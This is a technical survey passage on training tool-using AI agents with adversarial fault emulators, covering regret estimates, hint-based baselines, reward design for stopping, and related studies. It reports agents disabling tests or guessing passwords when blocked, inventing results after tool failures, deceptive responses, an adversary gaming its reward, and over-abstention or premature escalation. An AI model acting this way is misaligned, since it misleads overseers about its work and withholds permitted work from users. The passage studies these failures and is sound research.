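| Protagonist's success rate | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Antagonist's success rate | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Reward for failure | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
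| Antagonist's mean minus protagonist's mean | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Antagonist's best run minus protagonist's mean | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

A reward for failure ranks C first, but both estimates of regret rank B first and C last. A developer wants the regret ranking because the agent still has to learn to use `list_orders`.

PAIRED uses the antagonist's best run, which matters when the antagonist is weak. If the antagonist survives fault G 10% of the time and the protagonist never does, the difference of means is only 0.10, but using the antagonist's best of eight runs gives 0.57 on average. However, the best run may be a lucky guess. Fault C scores 0.07 for this reason, and the version of D that forces both agents to guess scores about 0.50.

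The difference of means gives D an average of 0, as it should. But if the developer raises negative estimates to zero, they no longer cancel out the ones that are positive by chance. With eight runs each, D would then earn about 0.10 on average.

### Choosing the antagonist

**A twin** starts from the same model and trains on the same faults. It has no unfair advantage, and it may find a recovery that the protagonist has missed. But if both have the same success rate *p*, their average difference is zero, even for a fault that a better agent would always survive. PAIRED's estimate gives the emulator an average reward of

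1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ − *p*,

which is highest when the agents succeed about 26% of the time. With an identical twin, regret is therefore just another reward for intermediate success, including its weakness for faults that force a guess.

A stronger model can recover from a fault long before the protagonist learns to, which shows that the fault is recoverable. Running the stronger model takes more compute, and the emulator may tend to generate faults so hard that all of the protagonist's runs in a group fail, leaving no training signal. A developer could use the stronger model to confirm that a fault is recoverable and leave the hardest faults for later.

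**An earlier checkpoint** is a copy of the agent saved at a previous stage of training. It would usually be worse than the current agent, so most faults would give zero or negative regret. It could still help detect lost skills. For example, if the agent used to retry after a timeout but now escalates at the first error, the earlier checkpoint succeeds where the current agent fails, and the emulator earns a reward for faults that reveal the change.

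The second agent can be **the same model with a hint**, which requires no second set of weights. The developer runs the agent with and without a sentence of advice, such as "if one lookup fails, try the other". The gap between the two results measures how much the agent would gain from already knowing the advice. This is the most practical option for language models, and two projects from 2026 provide evidence about it. Its weakness is that a hint may contain information the agent could never have found.

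Under group-relative training, an antagonist with its own weights learns much the same from regret as from its own success. When all its runs face the same fault, the protagonist's mean success is a constant in every run's regret, so subtracting the group average removes it.

### Training with hints

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model both to write environments as Python programs and to act in them. A separate call to the same model reads the program and writes a hint of a few sentences, which must not give the exact answer. The agent plays each environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and the regret estimate is the difference between the two average returns.

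One version of the system trains agents to use tools. Each environment has simulated tools, a stored state and three to five instructions from a user. The hint is a step-by-step plan, but the agent still has to find the right inputs by calling the tools. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 49.0% to 54.7% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, and from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, which tests longer tasks. The emulator did not insert faults, so any benefit for recovering from them is an inference.

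The gains also can't be credited to regret alone, because regret makes up 40% of the environment writer's reward. The other 60% depends on the agent's success rate without a hint and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. Under the settings Liu and colleagues used for their games, a fault that the agent never survives without the hint would earn at most 0.4, even if the agent always succeeded with it. The version of D that forces a guess would earn at least 0.6. The mixed reward would therefore still be higher for a fault the agent can't learn from than for one it can.

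The closest test of the reward used games instead of tools. With the mixed reward, the model's average across eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3. An alternative that rewarded unusually high or low success rates raised it to 55.9. The researchers didn't compare the mixed reward with a plain reward for failure.

With 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the regret estimate fell below zero for long periods, which the researchers attribute to hints that misled the agent. Both models still improved. In the tool-use version, a language model screened out impossible environments before the agent played them, so the system did not rely on regret to exclude them.

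### Environment Duels

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hints help nine models play text games. Each model wrote ten environments, which were games of up to 24 actions, and a hint for each. All nine models then played the 90 environments from four starting states, with and without the hints. After seeing how the others had played, each model could revise its environments and hints once, and all nine played again. The experiment took 12,960 episodes.

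The measure is hint lift, the success rate with the hint minus the rate without it. One revision raised the average hint lift from 6.3 to 13.4 points. Success without hints fell from 84.9% to 78.5%, while success with hints stayed near 92%. So the author models made their environments harder mostly in ways the hints could overcome, which is what a developer would want from an emulator. Their weights did not change, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would write if training rewarded them for hint lift.

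Hints from the strongest models turned 17.7% of the weakest models' successes into failures, often because the hints described an abstract mechanism and left the solver to work out what to do. A hint for an antagonist therefore has to suit the agent that will use it.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether hint lift predicts what a model learns. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.8-27B without hints on 200 new environments from each of four authors. The table compares the model's hint lift before training with its average gain across five benchmarks.

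| Author of the environments | Hint lift, in points | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 | 0.1 |

The gains follow the same order as hint lift. Difficulty alone would have predicted them poorly, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the hardest environments in the duel and its training set helped least. But with four authors, two of them tied, the orders would match by chance one time in 12. Each hint lift is also based on only about 40 pairs of attempts, so the difference between 17.5 and 5 points is about five attempts. The result is a good reason to try hint lift on tool faults, but there is too little data to establish how well hint lift predicts learning.

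### What a hint can prove about solvability

The audit of these environments shows how hints can mislead. Jin and colleagues checked every starting state in which all nine models had failed, either with the hint or without it. Only three of the 360 states qualified. Without a hint, every model had failed in all three. With a hint, eight models had succeeded in one of them and four in each of the other two.

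Two language models inspected the code and found a winning sequence of actions for each of the three cases, but both models and a human review judged all three invalid. In one, the player had to plan deliveries around deadlines that the game revealed only after delivery. In the other two, which came from a single environment, the stated rule for temperature changes did not match the code. The researchers excluded these cases from their results. If they had been rewarding authors for hint lift, the authors would have earned 89 points for one case and 44 for each of the others.

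The theory behind SPADE rules out such cases by assumption. Liu and colleagues prove that hint-based regret equals true regret if the hint always brings the agent up to the best result possible without one, and if the agent could learn to do equally well on its own. A hint that the refund should be $80 breaks both assumptions under fault C. The hinted agent succeeds every time and an agent without the hint succeeds 1% of the time, so the emulator earns 0.99.

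A hinted agent's success can prove that a fault is solvable without the hint if the hint's wording stays the same while the hidden facts change. Suppose the hint for fault B is "if one lookup fails, try the other", and the hinted agent succeeds in 95% of runs across many different prices. Its actions then depend only on fixed advice and on what the tools return. An agent without the hint could learn the same policy in training, so the fault is solvable at that success rate, apart from sampling error.

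The hint "trust `list_orders`" passes this test only if it stays the same when the false price moves to `get_order`. The hinted agent then fails half the time, so the hint no longer appears to solve the task. If the developer instead rewrites the hint each time to name the correct lookup, it supplies the fact the agent was missing, and the hinted agent's success is not evidence that an agent without the hint could succeed.

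The developer should also give the hinted agent some runs without faults. The hint "the price shown is $20 too low" would solve every run if the emulator always understated prices by $20, but it would produce wrong refunds whenever the tools worked. An agent that can't tell whether the tools are working needs one policy for both cases, so a useful hint has to work in both.

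## How a regret baseline goes wrong

A second agent's result can be a poor estimate of the best achievable result. When it is, an emulator rewarded for estimated regret benefits from any mistake that makes the gap between the agents look too large. Most of these mistakes are easy to fix, but the emulator is still rewarded for one kind of useless fault even when the developer measures regret perfectly.

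### An adversary that tells the agents apart

PAIRED assumes that the protagonist and the antagonist face the same environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of AI systems that surprised their designers, describes a case where this assumption failed. PAIRED's designers were trying to train agents to control a simulated robot, and the adversary could change the resistance of the robot's joints as it moved. The adversary seemed to push the protagonist noticeably harder and make the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores, which was the adversary's reward, and training did not work.

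The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the two agents apart. Perhaps the agents had begun to move differently, and the adversary could tell from the robot's current position which one was in control. The antagonist might then have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognise.

This can't happen in the hopping-robot experiment by Dennis and colleagues. The adversary observes only the time step, so the forces it applies can't depend on what the robot is doing, and both agents receive the same forces.

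An emulator that answers each call as it comes has far more information for telling the agents apart than a robot's position. It sees every call, and two language models may differ in their wording or in which tool they try first. Suppose the emulator identifies the agent correctly 80% of the time and disables both lookups whenever it takes the agent for the protagonist. Suppose also that both agents succeed in 95% of runs with working tools and 1% without lookups. The protagonist then succeeds 19.8% of the time and the antagonist 76.2%, so the estimated regret is 0.56 even though the agents are equally skilled.

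Fixing the fault plan before either agent starts would prevent this, but removing the agents' names from the transcript wouldn't. The plan must also have no conditions that effectively identify the agent. For example, the plan "take both lookups down if the first call is to `get_order`" is the same for both agents but hurts only the one that usually starts with `get_order`. The task is still solvable, because any agent can start with `list_orders`, but the agent would learn only a quirk of the emulator. Any condition in a plan should therefore treat interchangeable tools alike, as ToolMaze does when it breaks whichever tool in a group the agent calls first.

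### When one of the agents stops learning

When the antagonist is weak, the regret estimate misses faults that a better agent could survive. If both agents always retry a payment timeout immediately, the estimated regret under fault G is 0 instead of 1, and the emulator gets no reward for writing G again.

Dennis and colleagues suspected that a single antagonist might get stuck like this, so they also tried a population of agents, measuring regret as the best agent's return minus the population's average. In their mazes, the population did worse than one fixed antagonist. They think this is because the adversary and the antagonist can't coordinate when the antagonist keeps changing, and PAIRED's stronger guarantee depends on that coordination. A developer therefore needs to let the adversary and the antagonist coordinate on which fault to use, while preventing the emulator from helping the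 antagonist during a run.

The protagonist can get stuck too. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied PAIRED in a car-racing simulator where the adversary draws each track by placing 12 points. The protagonist fell behind early and never caught up. The antagonist did well even on easy tracks, so the adversary could keep earning regret from them, and the tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily, although both had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

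In mazes, the adversary settled too early on a narrow range of designs, and in one experiment its mazes became sparser as training went on.

Mediratta and colleagues tested two main repairs. An entropy bonus rewards the adversary and both agents for spreading their choices over more options. Copying adds a term to the protagonist's training that moves its action probabilities closer to the antagonist's. The table shows average success on 12 test mazes after training on mazes with 25 wall blocks.

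| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with copying | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR, which has no antagonist | 64% |

Copying helped here only when combined with the bonus. In car racing, the best version used the bonus and had each agent copy the other, and it beat Robust PLR. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus worked best alone. The bonus therefore looks like the safer choice, and copying is worth trying when the protagonist has clearly fallen behind.

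Both repairs could work with language models. Copying could mean adding the antagonist's successful runs to the protagonist's training data, though the developer would have to leave out lucky guesses. The bonus needs more care because an emulator can word the same outage in many ways. The bonus should reward variety in the plan, such as which tool fails, how and when, rather than in the wording.

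### Luck that looks like skill

PAIRED's use of the antagonist's best run makes sense in a fixed maze, where one success proves that a route exists. When a fault forces the agents to guess, it rewards luck. If both agents guess correctly with probability *p* and the antagonist gets *n* runs, the average estimate is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *p*.

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 16, the antagonist has a 56% chance of at least one success. The estimated regret is 0.56 − 0.05 = 0.51, although the two agents are equally good and neither can improve.

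Extra runs make this error larger. The estimate is 0.14 with four runs, 0.29 with eight and 0.91 with 64. In a version of fault G where the protagonist checks for the refund in 55% of runs and the antagonist always does, the regret is 0.45, and the protagonist could learn to remove it. With 16 runs, the emulator would still earn more reward from the fault that forces a guess.

Comparing the two averages removes this bias, but the estimate is still noisy. With 16 runs per agent, its standard error is about 0.08 when both agents succeed 5% of the time and 0.18 when both succeed half the time. This noise shrinks with more runs and favours neither useful nor useless faults.

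If the developer runs several antagonists and keeps the highest average, luck affects the result again, since the luckiest agent tends to be chosen. To avoid this, the developer can choose the best antagonist on one set of runs and measure its success on a fresh set. Rutherford and colleagues take a similar precaution when they test trained agents. They run each agent ten times on each of 10,000 solvable layouts to find those where it does worst, then run it again on those layouts and report only the new results.

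### When it pays to fail quickly

Regret is zero on an impossible fault only if all failures score the same. Suppose a successful refund earns 1, each call costs *c*, and every failed run ends in a call to `escalate`. Ignoring lucky guesses, an agent that makes *k* calls under fault C scores −*ck*. The best policy for C alone escalates immediately and scores −*c*. The agent's regret is therefore

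*c*(*k* − 1).

At 0.02 per call, trying six lookups before escalating gives a regret of 0.12.

This matters most once the agent is good at everything else. Suppose it retries after a single timeout in 98% of runs and escalates in the rest. Its regret under fault A is then about 0.04. Half of that comes from the runs where it escalates, and the other half arises because a policy designed for A alone would save a call by starting with `list_orders`. Fault C now gives the emulator three times as much reward as A.

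The agent can't remove its regret under C without doing worse elsewhere. When the first lookup times out, it doesn't know whether the fault is A or C, so retrying is sensible. A policy with no regret under C would escalate before looking anything up, and would fail every task it could have completed.

Small call costs don't invalidate the theorem about minimising worst-case regret, which requires failures to differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. With at most *H* calls, failures range from −*cH* to −*c*, and the worst success scores 1 − *cH*. The condition becomes

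*c*(*H* − 1) < 0.5.

With ten calls at 0.02 each, the left side is 0.18 and the condition holds, but at 0.06 each it is 0.54 and the condition fails. The theorem describes the policy that training should end with, so C can earn regret long before then, even when the condition holds. In Lava World, a grid game where stepping into lava ends the run, the condition fails completely because a slow success can score lower than a quick death.

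The simplest fix is to keep two scores. The agent's reward can include a penalty per call, while the emulator's reward uses only the checker's verdict, so every failure counts as 0. Penalizing calls only in successful runs, as PAIRED's speed bonus does, also works.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Some faults look identical to the agent but need opposite responses. If both lookups go down after the agent has found the price, and `issue_refund` times out, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through (the first version) or not (the second).

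An agent that retries with probability *r* succeeds with probability 1 − *r* in the first version and *r* in the second. The best policy for either version alone always succeeds, so the agent's regret is *r* in the first and 1 − *r* in the second. Whatever *r* is, one of these is at least 0.5. An emulator that chooses the version can therefore get a regret of at least 0.5 however long the agent trains. Once the agent's regret under fault B falls below 0.5, the emulator scores higher by writing these versions instead of B, even if the agent still fails nearly half its runs under B.

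*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this regret stagnation and illustrates it with two T-shaped mazes that look the same but have the goal on opposite sides. Success scores 1 and failure −1, so an agent that guesses has a regret of 1. The regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore ends up always choosing the T-mazes, so the agent rarely or never practises on mazes it could learn to solve.

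Their remedy is to minimise regret in rounds:

1. Train the agent and adversary as usual, until the adversary settles on the environments with the highest regret.
2. Fix what the agent does in every situation that can arise in those environments.
3. Let the adversary choose only from the remaining environments, and train the agent's behaviour in situations that it hasn't met before.
4. Repeat until the adversary has covered every environment.

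"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" proves that refining the policy in rounds keeps the original limit on worst-case regret, if each round reaches an equilibrium. Each new round also leaves the worst regret among the remaining environments the same or lower. The practical version, ReMiDi, runs for a few rounds, such as four. It stores the environments from each round and rejects new ones that the agent can't distinguish from those already stored.

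A game with 64 levers shows the problem most clearly. One lever is correct, and the adversary decides whether the agent can see which. A correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one −1 when the answer is visible, and both scores are multiplied by ten when it is hidden. Guessing blindly therefore gives a regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is never more than 2. Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR, which they gave exact regret values. When the answer was hidden, agents trained by either method chose correctly about one time in 64. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agents always chose correctly, but Robust PLR's agents did badly because they had almost never trained with it visible.

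The same pattern appeared with simulated robots. The adversary could either disturb a walking task or demand an arbitrary action that the robot had no way to know. The table shows the average return on ordinary walking afterwards.

| Robot | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce irreducible regret, but they note that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest this may be partly because inaccurate regret estimates keep the adversary from consistently finding the environments with the highest regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. Tool faults also seem more prone to stagnation than mazes, since many different breakdowns produce the same timeout message.

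ReMiDi requires knowing which situations each environment can produce. The researchers could calculate this exactly, but a developer can't for an emulator that writes free text. Two versions of the payment timeout would also count as distinguishable if the emulator worded them differently, even if the wording told the agent nothing useful. Fixed error templates would prevent that. For pairs the developer already knows about, letting software choose the version at random is simpler, as with the two versions of fault D.

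### Adversaries that sabotage

In some training games, the adversary is a partner in the task instead of the designer of an environment. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an adversary tends to sabotage the task. In one small game, the partner has an option that gives a reward of −1 whatever the learner does. An adversary rewarded for the learner's failures always picks that option.

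Their rule allows an adversary to behave only in ways that would maximise its own task reward with at least one possible partner. It can follow a convention the learner doesn't expect, but it can't simply block the task. To enforce this, they train each adversary solely to succeed alongside a helper called a manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that the adversary, in learning to work with it, picks up habits that expose the learner's weaknesses. To do this, the manipulator must calculate how its behaviour will change the adversary's next training update.

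Rational policy gradient was tested in a game where two agents collect red or green coins and score when they meet with matching colours. Neither could see where the other was. With ordinary PAIRED, the learner's average reward by the end of training was 0.13, and with the new rule it was 0.93. The trained learners then faced two kinds of adversary that obeyed the rule. The learner from ordinary PAIRED scored 0.50 and 0.42, and the one trained with the new rule scored 0.84 and 0.85.

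In a cooking game, a trained agent normally scored 240 with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with an adversary that obeyed the rule. The agent had learned to pass its partner clockwise and the adversary went anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. This is a real weakness that the agent could learn to correct.

The idea suits simulated users better than simulated tools. A customer who never gives an order number is sabotaging the task, but a competent agent could help one who gives it only when asked. A tool has no goal, so a developer would have to define sensible behaviour for it, which leads back to the tests of fairness. The antagonist and protagonist also need separate copies of the emulated shop, because in a shared one the antagonist could sabotage the protagonist, for example by refunding the order first.

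The method would be hard to use with language models. The researchers mostly used networks with two layers of 64 units. For one family of algorithms, adding manipulators made training three times slower. Estimating the manipulators' effect on the adversary's learning also required large batches, and there is no proof that training ends in sensible behaviour. For an emulator, software limits are a much easier way to prevent sabotage.

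### Estimating regret from one agent

Several methods avoid these problems with the antagonist by not having one. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues build on Prioritized Level Replay, or PLR, which generates environments at random, scores them and returns to the ones with the highest scores. They estimate regret in two ways, both of which use the agent's own prediction of its return:

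- **Positive value loss** averages the amounts by which the agent's results exceed its predictions, and counts disappointing results as zero.
- **Maximum Monte Carlo**, or MaxMC, subtracts the prediction from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that environment.

Their improved version, Robust PLR, trains the agent only on replayed environments and uses new random ones just to score them. Training on random environments favours policies that do well in typical cases rather than ones that minimise worst-case regret. Although Robust PLR discarded part of the training data, it did better than the original in both mazes and car racing. In mazes, both versions did better after fewer than 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. Adding replay improved PAIRED, but in car racing it still did worse than training on random tracks.

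These results show that replay works, but not that the scores measure regret. Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in a robot-navigation simulator, using 2,500 layouts spread evenly across the range of success rates. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a success rate *p* and is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. It correlated slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour layouts that the agent could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to solved layouts.

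The stored layouts confirmed this. Across four combinations of method and score, the agent already succeeded in 84–97% of its attempts, and the layouts' average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25. Layouts chosen directly for learnability averaged 0.22, and the agent succeeded in 59% of its attempts on those.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the poor correlation in their experiment comes from the agent's predictions, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return well. Suppose the only reward is 1 for success at the end, and the agent's prediction stays at its true success rate *p*. With probability *p* the agent succeeds, and its return exceeds the prediction by 1 − *p*. Without discounting, the average positive value loss is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is exactly learnability. The poor correlation therefore points to poor predictions.

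Group-relative training, the usual method for tool-using agents, doesn't produce value predictions, but a developer could use the group's success rate instead. Positive value loss would then reward faults with intermediate success rates, including those that force the agent to guess. Luck would be a bigger problem for MaxMC. If an agent guesses correctly 1% of the time under fault C, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs. After one correct guess, the highest recorded return is 1, and the estimated regret stays at about 0.99.

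Exact regret did much better. When Rutherford and colleagues sampled only solvable layouts, the best possible success rate was 1, so 1 − *p* closely measured regret. This score matched learnability on both the agents' worst layouts and a hand-designed test set. Without the restriction to solvable layouts, it did badly because it favoured impossible ones.

If an emulator's software guarantees a route that the agent can find, a reward for the agent's failure can replace the antagonist. The developer still needs a step limit or a bonus for speed.

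Replay could also let a prompted emulator with fixed weights propose the faults while software chooses which to repeat. The emulator would then have no reward to exploit, but the selection would still favour faults whose regret the score overestimates. Replay depends entirely on what the generator proposes, as Jiang and colleagues warn, so no selection rule will find fault G if the emulator never writes it.

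### What the repairs cost

No published test applies these repairs to ordinary tool faults, so their value there is inferred. The table lists the repairs that seem practical for language models and assumes the developer already runs both agents eight times under each fault.

| Repair | Problem it addresses | Extra runs per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one plan for both agents in advance | Collusion | None |
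| Compare the agents' average results | Luck | None |
| Reward the emulator on pass or fail only | Cheap failure | None |
| Let software choose between look-alike versions | Irreducible regret | None |
| Reward variety in the fault plans | Narrow range of faults | None |
| Train on the antagonist's reliable successes | Protagonist falls behind | None, but more training |
| Run a stronger solver when both agents always fail | Weak antagonist | Up to eight |

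The antagonist accounts for most of the extra runs. For 1,000 faults, the protagonist makes 8,000 runs and the antagonist another 8,000. If both agents fail every run under 200 of the faults, trying a stronger solver on those adds at most 1,600 runs, for a total of up to 17,600. A developer whose software guarantees a findable route can use 1 − *p* as the reward and needs only the protagonist's 8,000 runs.

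Eight runs per agent are enough to train an emulator, because the noise averages out over many faults, but they are too few to judge a single fault. When both agents succeed about half the time, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of 0.25. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 50 runs per agent, so a developer should reserve that many runs for faults that the training will reuse many times.

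Replay and direct selection for learnability need even more runs. In Rutherford and colleagues' experiments, Robust PLR used twice as many environment steps as ordinary PLR. In the single-robot tests, their own method, which selects directly for learnability, ran the agent for 2,000 steps on each of 5,000 random layouts before each set of 50 updates. With a tool-using language model, the same approach would have to work with far fewer candidate faults.

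## Faults that cannot be fixed and learning to stop

An agent trained only on recoverable faults learns to keep trying no matter what. Real services sometimes go down with no substitute, and then the agent should stop, report what failed and hand the case to a person. A developer who has removed impossible faults from training may therefore want to put some back. But rewarding the agent for stopping could teach it to give up on tasks it could finish.

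### The case for keeping some

The clearest evidence that training only on solvable problems does harm comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition problems that all had answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it refused 8% and made up answers to most of the rest.

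Tool-using agents also persist too long. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and blocked some of them, for example by making the source folder read-only. In 98.6% of runs that needed outside help, the agent saw enough evidence to know it, after about 7.5 steps on average. It then made another 39 calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests, and every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had seen enough evidence to stop.

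OpenAI tested for similar behaviour by giving models difficult or impossible tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Strong models can therefore avoid this, though these figures don't show which part of the training made the difference.

### Agents that invent results

An agent that can't get a result may also make one up. Kaynar and colleagues measured how often this happens in 2,100 faulted runs of their tasks with real files and databases. Each task has one target tool call, and the fault occurs the first time the agent makes that call. A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one.

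| Agent | Invented result | Correct | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents invented results in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, and in 15.3% when it refused permission. One agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

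Endless retrying and inventing results were largely separate problems. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times invented a result 7.0% of the time, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. Most invented results came from agents accepting bad data the first time. Telling agents to report missing data and never fabricate values lowered the overall invention rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data.

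Every task in this study had an alternative route by design, so the faults were recoverable, and in the runs with no result the agent had failed to find that route. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with no alternative route. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had one tool, and every call to it returned the same unusable reply. It gave a false value or a false excuse in 14.1% of responses. It never did so when the tool reported an error, but did so in 45.3% of responses when the reply had the status "ok" and a redacted value. Requiring the model to state, before it answered, whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate to 0.87% without any training.

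These results suggest that training on fault C, where both lookups return errors, may teach an agent little about honesty, because it may already report an ordinary outage honestly. It could learn more from a different impossible fault, in which both lookups report success but black out the price. That fault is still fair, because the agent can see that the price is missing. Fault E, where both lookups show the same false price, is unfair because the agent has no reason to stop.

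### The case for leaving them out

Most checkers give an honest report of failure the same score as an invented answer. With such a checker, training on a fault that cannot be fixed either teaches the agent nothing or rewards a lucky guess. *Bench2Robust* has this problem in its no-route scenario, because its reward gives no credit for stopping.

If the developer changes the checker, the agent may then stop too soon. Chen and colleagues found a small effect of this kind without any training. When they gave agents a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions on when to use it, the share of blocked runs that reached the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. But in ten runs with a temporary fault, agents escalated without repairing anything, even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success on recoverable faults fell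 from 70.1% to 63.7%. Rewarding escalation could make these premature escalations much more common.

### What a reward for stopping pays

Suppose a lookup fails, and the agent believes with probability 0.7 that the task is still solvable. If it is, the agent would succeed 40% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success, trying is worth

0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

If stopping earns a reward of 0.3 in any run, the agent does better by quitting than by continuing, even though most of these tasks are solvable. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives reasoning language models a fixed reward for stopping and adjusts its size to control how often they stop.

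Suppose instead that the agent earns a reward *r* for stopping only in runs labelled impossible. Those make up 30% of runs, so stopping is worth 0.3*r* on average. Quitting pays only if

0.3*r* > 0.28,

which means *r* must exceed about 0.93. A reward of 0.3 is now worth only 0.09, and the agent does better by trying.

This protection depends on the labels. If 5% of solvable runs carry the label "impossible" by mistake, stopping earns the reward in 33.5% of runs, and the threshold falls to about 0.84. A reward of 0.9 would then lead the agent to quit, although it would be safe with perfect labels. (This assumes that the checker still gives full marks for a completed task.)

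Both calculations also assume that the agent can't stop once it has tried, as when it pays a guessed refund. An agent that can try a second lookup and still escalate has more reason to try. Even with the fixed reward of 0.3, trying first is worth

0.28 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.496,

before any cost for extra calls. But the gain over stopping at once shrinks with the agent's skill. An agent that succeeds on only 5% of solvable tasks gains about 0.025 by trying first, and two extra calls at 0.02 each would cost more than that. A fixed reward for stopping is therefore most dangerous early in training, before the agent has learned to recover.

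### How training can exaggerate the incentive

Group-relative training can lead an agent to stop even when the reward for stopping is small. Suppose seven of eight runs stop immediately for the same fixed reward, and the eighth attempts the task. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, whether stopping earns 0.3 or 0.03. An agent that succeeds 28% of the time therefore learns to stop in both cases.

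*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for question answering. In its setting, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses a set penalty, and declining scores 0. Once answers become rare, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size, so training favours answering only where the model is right more than half the time.

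The reward for stopping only in impossible runs has the same weakness. When most runs stop, any such reward has the same effect as a reward of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.93. Leaving out the division restores the reward's intended size.

That alone may not prevent a collapse. Che and colleagues show that a model can drift towards refusing everything if answering every question would lose points on average. In their experiments, it took a 1.5-billion-parameter model fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, so the training curve looks like an improvement. A KL penalty gives little protection because its effect weakens as refusal becomes nearly certain.

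One proposed remedy is to have the model always answer and report its confidence, and to have software withhold low-confidence answers after training. A tool-using agent would have to report its confidence before any irreversible step, such as a payment.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that the outcome depends on how quickly the model improves. In one run on school mathematics, the penalty for wrong answers made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The model started at about 70% but passed 75% within 40 steps and kept answering. With a much larger penalty, a model declined even problems it had always solved before training. A developer might therefore teach recovery first and reward stopping later, though nobody seems to have tested that order with tool faults.

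### Training that has taught models to stop

Shi and colleagues restored refusals by replacing 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions. A model received a reward of 1 for refusing an unanswerable problem or correctly answering an answerable one, and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

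Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduce accuracy more. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45% accuracy on the answerable ones, compared with 55% when all the problems had answers. The calculation above may explain the drop. If 10% of runs are impossible and the agent succeeds on 40% of the others, the reward for stopping would have to exceed 3.6 before quitting every run became the better strategy. If half are impossible, the threshold falls to 0.4.

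Their labels were imperfect. A language model rewrote the problems, and about 87% of the rewrites in a sample were truly unanswerable.

The closest published evidence on training with faulty tools comes from OpenAI's 2025 work on GPT-5. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including some where OpenAI had disabled the tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. In tests with broken browsing tools, GPT-5's reasoning version gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3. For coding tasks with an obstacle, the figures were 17% and 47%. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and a low rate of deception doesn't show whether GPT-5 also gave up on tasks it could have completed.

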